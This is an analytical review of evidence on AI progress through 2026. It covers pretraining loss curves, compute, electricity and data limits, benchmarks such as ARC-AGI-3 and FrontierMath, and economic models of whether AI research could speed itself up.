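The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI fixed problems in its training and caught up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than it had been using for pretraining. In gw's account, once the training problems were fixed, OpenAI applied the stored-up research and trained a few progressively larger models. There was enough time to do this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation that any other must beat.

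The 2020 scaling law allows a rough check. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 in a year corresponds to a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, far below the 11-fold increase that general trends in chips and methods would have allowed. A fall of 0.156 corresponds to an increase of about 45-fold, well above that trend. Two years of unused gains at 11-fold a year would come to more than 120-fold, so such a backlog could account for the whole 0.156 fall. The law's exponent comes from older models and different text, so only the broad pattern is informative, but catching up would produce that pattern.

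Others attribute the recent speed-up to AI systems, especially coding agents, that help researchers build the next models. If gw's explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster. The figures so far cover too short a period to tell which explanation is right. According to 自由時報, Pachocki warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027. This suggests that he expects the largest effect in the future, though AI could still have contributed something in 2026.

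The third possibility is measurement error. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the curve's shape. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

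Changing the tokenizer can change a model's loss even if the model is no better or worse. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens, and a model's loss averages 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 larger tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its average is now 1.00. A change like this could have hidden some real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. It couldn't explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

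The choice of test text is a more serious problem. If a company adds more code to its training data, its model will get better at predicting code, whether or not it gets better at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training data as something developers were still working out.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published a loss curve for its models since Claude 1 in 2023. The curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on a combined measure of ability.

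According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so the curves don't show whose models predict better.

Anthropic's steady progress still suggests that OpenAI's flat stretch was largely OpenAI's own problem. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, because the internet had run out of useful text or because the method no longer worked, Anthropic should have run into it too. This fits gw's explanation better than the one based on AI assistance, because Anthropic's researchers also had coding agents and their curve bent less.

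### Less compute than expected

McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, in many cases far fewer. Scaling laws have led many people to assume that each new model needs vastly more compute than the last.

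Outside estimates put GPT-4's training, which finished in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute, whereas fourfold growth each year would have multiplied it by more than 60 in only three years. This is strong evidence against PollardsRho's objection, at least for the final training of a single model. Companies also use compute for experiments, generating training data and running models for customers, and that total may have grown much faster.

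Much of the gain must then have come from better models or better data. A more efficient design or training algorithm should help in every field, but better data, such as thousands of programming problems with automatic tests, helps mainly in the field it covers, and someone has to produce more for the next field. Progress that depended mostly on data would fit the uneven abilities of current models. It would also make continued improvement without AGI more likely, at least until someone had produced data for most kinds of work.

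Loss curves can't separate the effect of new data from that of a new design. A developer could separate them by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then comparing both with the original. Raschka makes a simpler request, for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. This would show how much of the 2026 drop came from larger training runs and how much from using compute more efficiently.

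### Limits on money and electricity

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project whose panels periodically assess the field, says that scaling is reaching its limits. This is hard to reconcile with the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for 2026, but the claim is stronger if it refers to how fast companies can keep adding hardware.

A 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that individual AI companies would have 1-gigawatt (GW) data-centre campuses in 2026, such as the one built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. A 5 GW campus would cost about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply. The commenter saw too few plans for 5 GW campuses by 2028 to be confident that compute would keep growing at the same pace after 2026, and thought the campuses might arrive between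 2029 and 2031 instead.

At $40 billion per gigawatt, quadrupling compute every year soon becomes unaffordable. If chips deliver 40% more computation each year for the same money and electricity, a company must multiply its spending and power use by about 2.9 each year. Starting from 1 GW, it would need 23 GW and more than $900 billion after three years, or about 5% of average US electricity use and 3% of annual US economic output. A year later it would need 67 GW and $2.7 trillion. Growth at this rate would almost certainly have to slow by about 2030.

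Epoch AI reached a similar date with a different method. In 2024 it estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips.

But companies could still make training runs much larger before they reached that point, using data centres of a size they were already building, provided that they diverted chips from other uses. A 1 GW campus might hold half a million of Nvidia's 2025 chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the campus could carry out about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, about 40 times the 10²⁶ that McCandlish mentioned.

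Progress would also continue after spending stopped rising. A company with a constant budget would get 40% more compute each year from better chips. If methods kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, its effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of 11-fold, and progress would slow to 57% of its earlier speed. People who expect steady but non-transformative gains can cite this slowdown. Those who expect AGI can reply that several years of rapid growth would come before the slowdown, and that even the slower rate is fast.

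### Is there enough text?

Sutskever is right that there is only one internet, but its text will last longer than his remark suggests. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public, human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

The amount of text a model needs grows more slowly than compute. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens for each adjustable value. With *N* = *D*/20, compute is 0.3*D*², so 100 times the compute needs only ten times the text. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. The full 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 270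 times as large.

Developers often train smaller models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run. This uses up the stock of text sooner, and much of that text is of poor quality. But developers can train on the same text several times, add images and video, or have models write new training material.

Reinforcement learning depends more on problems than on text, and computers can generate unlimited problems in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. A data shortage is therefore more likely to slow progress on work that is hard to check than to stop progress everywhere. This would widen the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

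### The cost of running models

A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If the improvements since 2024 came mainly from letting models write more and more before they answer, running costs could make the best models uneconomic even while their scores kept rising.

A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes a simple test. Compare how quickly running costs double with how quickly the time horizon doubles. If costs double every *a* months and horizons every *b* months, the cost of each human hour of work changes every year by a factor of

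2^(12/*a* − 12/*b*)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, and the cost of a run doubles every six months, then in a year horizons grow tenfold and costs fourfold. Each hour's worth of human work becomes 60% cheaper. The gains would be unsustainable only if costs doubled faster than horizons. The Redwood post concludes that such cost growth is probably not the source of most recent progress.

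High running costs also tend to delay the use of an ability rather than prevent it. If a model costs ten times a worker's wage to do the same job, and the price of that level of ability halves each year, its cost will match the wage in a little over three years. If the price falls by 90% a year, this will take one year. AI could therefore reach a given level in tests some time before employers find it worth paying for, and the delay would be longest for tasks that require the most reasoning.

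## Tests of the abilities that current systems may lack

Models can get better at prediction and cheaper to run without gaining all the abilities that most jobs require. Two essays from 2025 argue that current methods will never produce some of these abilities. Later tests have confirmed some of their claims and refuted others.

### Two arguments that present methods will not become general

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, expected language models to keep improving without becoming AGI. Ruthenis thought larger pretrained models would bring only subtle benefits. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable at particular tasks, but its effects would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification".

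Ruthenis observed that models often excel at one task and fail at a very similar one, whereas a person who can do one can usually do the other. Ruthenis concluded that models can solve only the problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, plus close variations. In this view, software agents broke down once a program became complicated, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops, because an agent's situation during a long task gradually becomes unlike anything it has memorised. Ruthenis also thought that models couldn't recognise good ideas, and that people who brainstorm with a model pick out the promising suggestions themselves but credit the model.

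Ruthenis made one exception, for AI that solved mathematics, because the consequences would be impossible to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. Ruthenis also did not rule out AGI, since someone would probably find a different approach to AI in the 2030s.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little data, and that a large set of slowly learned skills is no substitute. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before reaching the top league. Someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so on these figures people learn the game more than 2,500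 times faster. AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended. Some leading players thought its win rate levelled off because opponents had worked out how to beat it.

The post gives five reasons why more data and computing power won't close this gap:

- Scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, according to a calculation by Toby Ord.
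- Models can't learn from video in the way they learn from text.
- Many skills leave few records. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because of privacy concerns.
- Most jobs keep changing, and people adapt to the changes with little new data.
- Language models had read almost everything ever written, but had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field.

The electricity argument is weak because it assumes that further progress requires another equally enormous increase. Models improved quickly in 2026 even though most of that year's Claude models took comparatively little compute to train.

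### Learning unfamiliar games

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize included a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive" intelligence, because the player has all the information from the start. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games in which the player has to obtain the information by experimenting.

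ARC Prize tests commercial models and runs a contest for systems that work without internet access. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that ran an open model on very modest hardware.

| Test | System | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest winner | 24.03% | Contest limits |
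| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | Contest limits |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder | 87.22% | Four graphics processors, 12 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 contest winner | 72.56% | Contest limits |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Frieder | 75.56% | One graphics processor, nine hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The scores are only roughly comparable because some come from private puzzles and others, including Frieder's, come from public leaderboards. The contest results are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, since the contestants built their systems for these puzzles.

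Astra scored higher and cost less to run when it reasoned for longer before each move. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, which cost $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort, which cost a little over half as much. The cost fell because Astra made fewer moves at maximum effort and so needed fewer calls to the model. ARC Prize also noticed that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game.

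This is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's view that models only solve close variations on problems they have seen. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, because ARC Prize publishes some of its games. But each game has its own rules, and Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on almost every level, which would be unlikely if it relied on memorised solutions.

### Learning after training

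A company normally stops adjusting a model's internal numbers before releasing it. Continuing to adjust them while the model is in use risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. When they adjusted the whole model, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they adjusted only the small set of memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11%. A loss of that size would still be a serious problem for a system that had to learn on the job.

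In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Without seeing the text again, the model answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly, up from 33%. However, it got worse at questions about earlier passages as it studied new ones.

Developers usually avoid the problem by storing memories as text outside the model. Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time, then record the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any useful scripts in files they can reread. They learn each game without changing the model's internal numbers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain from having GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it became too long. With these two settings, GPT-5.6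 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A model can therefore adapt during a task even though its internal numbers are frozen. The Effective Altruism Forum post did not account for this. But written notes work best for rules that someone can state, and a therapist's sense of when to stay silent is hard to write down. Frieder's agents also never had to remember what they learned for more than nine hours. A better test would give an agent several months of work at one organisation and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

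### How much data a model needs

The AlphaStar comparison is about learning from scratch, which people still do with far less data. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while the 18 trillion tokens needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations contain more than 100,000 times as many.

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, people and models both start with years of relevant experience and have to learn something new. Astra needed less new experience than most people did. This second kind of efficiency matters more for replacing workers, because one pretrained model can be used for thousands of different jobs.

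The forum post's point about missing records is stronger. If a model's training data includes hardly any therapy sessions, the model must either learn the skill from a few examples or transfer it from other subjects. The ARC games show that a model can learn rules from a few examples when the game reports success or failure. A therapist may wait months for such feedback or never get it.

### Reliability

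A model may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. METR's curve for GPT-5 implies an 80% chance of success on 25-minute tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about half a minute. The half-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, and the professionals METR hired also failed some of their attempts.

Later models are much stronger but still make avoidable mistakes. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model completed some that no public model had completed before but occasionally misread detailed instructions. Models appear to do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks.

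An automatic check can make an unreliable model reliable. Suppose a model finds a correct proof one time in ten, and a program can recognise correct proofs. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Without any way to check the answers, the attempts would still produce about five correct proofs, but nobody could tell them from the 45 or so wrong ones.

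### Mathematics

Checking is easiest in mathematics, where AI has also made its most impressive gains. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write original problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models.

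In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from the easier sets. The average team solved 19%. Specialists with weeks to work would do much better, so this baseline reflects speed and breadth more than the limits of human ability.

AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. This conjecture implies two other central conjectures of analysis. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI put into Lean, a programming language that checks every step. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

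These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce correct new ideas, a claim that was already doubtful when the forum post appeared in November 2025. They also refute Ruthenis's claim, taken literally, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. A sceptic could reply that the models combined techniques invented by people. In November 2026 a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that one form of quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, but said the company had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). But mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing techniques.

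AI has not fully met Ruthenis's exception, because P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and other famous problems were still open in late November. Ruthenis also doubted that AI would transform mathematics by proving things faster, because no program can check whether an idea is worth pursuing. The proofs so far answer questions that people had already chosen, so they provide little evidence about this.

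### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that are relevant to AI research but have no answer a program can check. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful.

METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can pass and still not be good enough to use. The METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, probably in part because each result needs an expert's time and opinion.

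METR saw the same contrast when it tested individual models before their release. Claude Mythos 5 did well on software but badly on an open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

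In METR's other judgement task, which METR (2026) had also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, models rated philosophical arguments. The arguments come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025). They collected 951 critiques of 442 positions on ethics, decision theory, politics and other subjects, and scored each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for attributes such as strength, correctness and clarity. They could not say which moral theory is true, but they thought experts could often agree on whether an objection to one is any good.

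One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise hides the moral claim.

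Cooper and colleagues then measured how often models ranked critiques of the same position in the wrong order. They weighted each mistake by the difference between the two human scores, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one counted far more than swapping two with similar scores.

| Model | Ranking error | Improvement on random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 0% |
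| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 27% |
| o1 | 0.122 | 29% |
| o3 | 0.094 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 54% |

The scores have margins of error of about 0.02, so only the larger differences are informative. The human standard is also narrow, since Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques and the other raters far fewer. AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and often recognizable by their style, so a model could score well by marking down that style without judging the quality of the critiques. Still, models improved greatly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on a task that no program can mark without human ratings. According to Newsroom America, models still fell short of people on it in November 2026.

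### Does training on verifiable tasks carry over?

The central dispute is whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming also improves this kind of judgement. If it does, today's methods could produce general ability even without a way to check every kind of work. Otherwise, progress on open-ended work will depend on pretraining or a new kind of training.

Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the benefits of reasoning do not carry over to philosophy. They compared ten pairs of models in which one reasoned at length before answering and the other did not. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was negligible, at about 0.001. Their best guess is that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that this training does not generalise to philosophy.

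The comparison is less decisive than it looks because in several pairs, including all four from Anthropic, the two versions were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training, so any improvement in the model's underlying judgement would appear in both versions. The two pairs from the French company Mistral are more informative because they compare separately trained models. The reasoning model did better in both pairs, but by less than the margin of error.

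The results for OpenAI's models fit carry-over better. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily with reinforcement learning, and both made fewer errors than GPT-4o, o3 by a wide margin. But OpenAI may have changed much else between these models, including their pretraining and how it taught them to follow instructions.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues first examined more than 20 open models and found that most of those good at mathematics had not improved in other fields. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. However, the other fields included science questions, programming and planning, which mostly have answers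 that a computer can check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over between verifiable tasks, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves judgement.

WeirdML, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, may be another example. If progress on it did not accelerate because developers had not trained models for its unusual format, then gains on some programming tasks can carry over only partly to others.

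On balance, skills learned through reinforcement learning seem to transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent, and less the more those tasks differ from the ones used in training. This would explain why models can prove famous conjectures but cannot yet design a useful test of AI. It supports continued but uneven improvement more than either a plateau or a rapid rise to AGI.

Developers could also make more tasks verifiable. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions by having another model mark each answer against a checklist. This worked better than asking for a single overall grade. Ruthenis expected that methods using one AI to grade another would give only a fixed, one-time improvement. The grader certainly limits these methods, because a model that gives a high grade to the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument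 would reward other models for writing it.

### Which missing abilities have appeared?

People who expect AGI often reply that AI keeps acquiring abilities that sceptics call impossible, and they are right about several items on these two lists. Models have produced new mathematics and learned unfamiliar games quickly. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 also finished the long role-playing game Pokémon FireRed, so game-playing agents no longer always get stuck in loops. Software agents can now handle much more complicated programs than they could in early 2025.

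Current systems have only partly acquired other abilities. Agents can take notes, but adjusting a model after training still damages what it learned earlier. Learning from video has advanced, though the results fall well short of learning a trade by watching someone work. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Veo 3, a model trained to generate video, could solve simple mazes and pick out objects without training for either task.

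Models still lag far behind people in two abilities. They need vastly more data to learn from scratch, and they are poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The need for data may not prevent AGI, since AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. Poor judgment about ideas is a more serious obstacle because so much skilled work consists of choosing what to do.

Sceptics' failed predictions about AI are not necessarily encouraging for people who expect AGI, because the sceptics may have overestimated what the tests required rather than underestimated AI. A commenter on *A Bear Case* pointed out that researchers have often wrongly assumed that a task requires general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

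ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are much broader than chess, and the same general-purpose model excelled at both, so their results are only partly comparable to Deep Blue's. But a program can check the answers to both tests. If models soon design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, that success will be harder to dismiss by comparing it to Deep Blue's.

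## Models of whether AI research can speed itself up

Current models are poor judges of research ideas, but AI companies already use them to write code and run experiments. If this work makes the next model better at AI research, and that model improves its successor by even more, progress will accelerate. Economists have tried to work out how large the gains from each round would have to be for this to happen. In many of their economic models, they hold computing power fixed to test whether better software, such as more efficient designs and training methods, would be enough.

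### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company can get out of a fixed set of chips, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. The simplest model assumes that

*A* ∝ *E*^*r*

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so their total effort each year is proportional to *A*.

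For *A* to double, *E* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, so it takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long.

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
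|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | equal | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Economists often write the same model in the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this notation *r* = λ/β.

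With *r* = 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 3.4 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. The essay calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never fell below three months, a company could complete at most 40 cycles in ten years, and efficiency would still be finite after 40 finite improvements. Efficiency could still grow faster than exponentially, because each cycle could bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

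The other assumptions matter more in practice. They are that AI can replace everything people contribute, that experiments never run short of chips, and that the returns to research stay the same as researchers use up the easier improvements.

The model underestimates how much AI research can speed itself up, for two reasons. It includes only efficiency gains, so its AI researchers grow in number but don't get smarter. It also leaves out the extra money that a company with better models can earn and spend on chips.

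### Estimates of the returns to research

If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. The returns to research, *r*, then equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) used this method. It used an estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study that software efficiency triples each year. It assumed that effort also tripled, because the staff of leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

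The result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress they use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pretraining, especially for small models. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated progress across all stages of training, as did Anson Ho in a later article. If effort tripled every year, their figures imply very different values of *r*:

| Estimate of software progress | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
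|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last. At the top, it would take about 0.7 times as long.

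Earlier, in 2024, Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns for older kinds of software. They put *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition and slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, but warned that all such estimates have serious statistical problems. The image-recognition data covered only about ten years, and neither kind of software does anything as varied as AI research.

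Forethought, a research organisation, has made the most detailed case that software alone could be enough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also ask whether the returns exceed 1, and treat limited computing power and the time needed to train new models as possible obstacles. Later that year Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the process with starting values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2, and let *r* fall as software approached its limits. Less than one year brought more than three years of progress at the recent pace in about 60% of their simulations, and more than ten years of progress in about 20%.

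Even their median, *r* = 1.2, gives only gentle acceleration at first, with each doubling taking 11% less time than the last. A modest error in measuring software progress or research effort could mean that each doubling actually takes longer than the last.

### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity was falling in almost every area they studied. In computer chips it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies increased their research effort by about the same factor.

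This result is compatible with a high *r*, although people often cite it against self-accelerating AI. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but far more slowly in chips. If chips alone could have done the work of chip designers, an *r* of 5 would have been more than enough for acceleration.

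Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a similar model for AI in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it had cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely than it would be with constant research productivity, but doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

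### Thorstad's argument against a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses falling research productivity as part of his argument against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even very fast exponential growth would be too slow for some versions of this claim. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. By contrast, in one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

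Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that its proponents need many excellent reasons to expect it. Rapid growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that became infinite in 2026, but birth rates fell. Research also tends to become less productive. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

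Defenders of growth models can fairly reply that their models already include falling research productivity, through β. Evidence from drugs, crops and chips shows that β is above zero, but only evidence about AI software can show whether β is large enough to prevent acceleration. That evidence is currently inconclusive.

They can also reply that a model doesn't need to hold all the way to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares such models to exponential growth models, which often fit the early stages well, until a limit such as overcrowding slows growth. AI progress could accelerate for two years, then level off far above human ability. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against Bostrom's 18-month curve but much weaker against a short period of acceleration. It also doesn't address the possibility that AI reaches superintelligence through steady progress.

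### Bottlenecks

Some parts of research may not speed up however many AI researchers a company has. Suppose that a project takes ten weeks, and that for five of them everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so research could at most double in speed. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole project goes

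1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

times as fast. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up only 1.8-fold. If it does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up 5.3-fold, and the limit is tenfold even if AI does its share instantly.

The slow part could be human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all contribute to the result and cannot easily replace one another. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of its AI on tasks the AI can already do. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up in the formula above rises from 10-fold to 20-fold. AI that is better at judging research ideas might therefore speed up research more than millions of extra AI programmers would.

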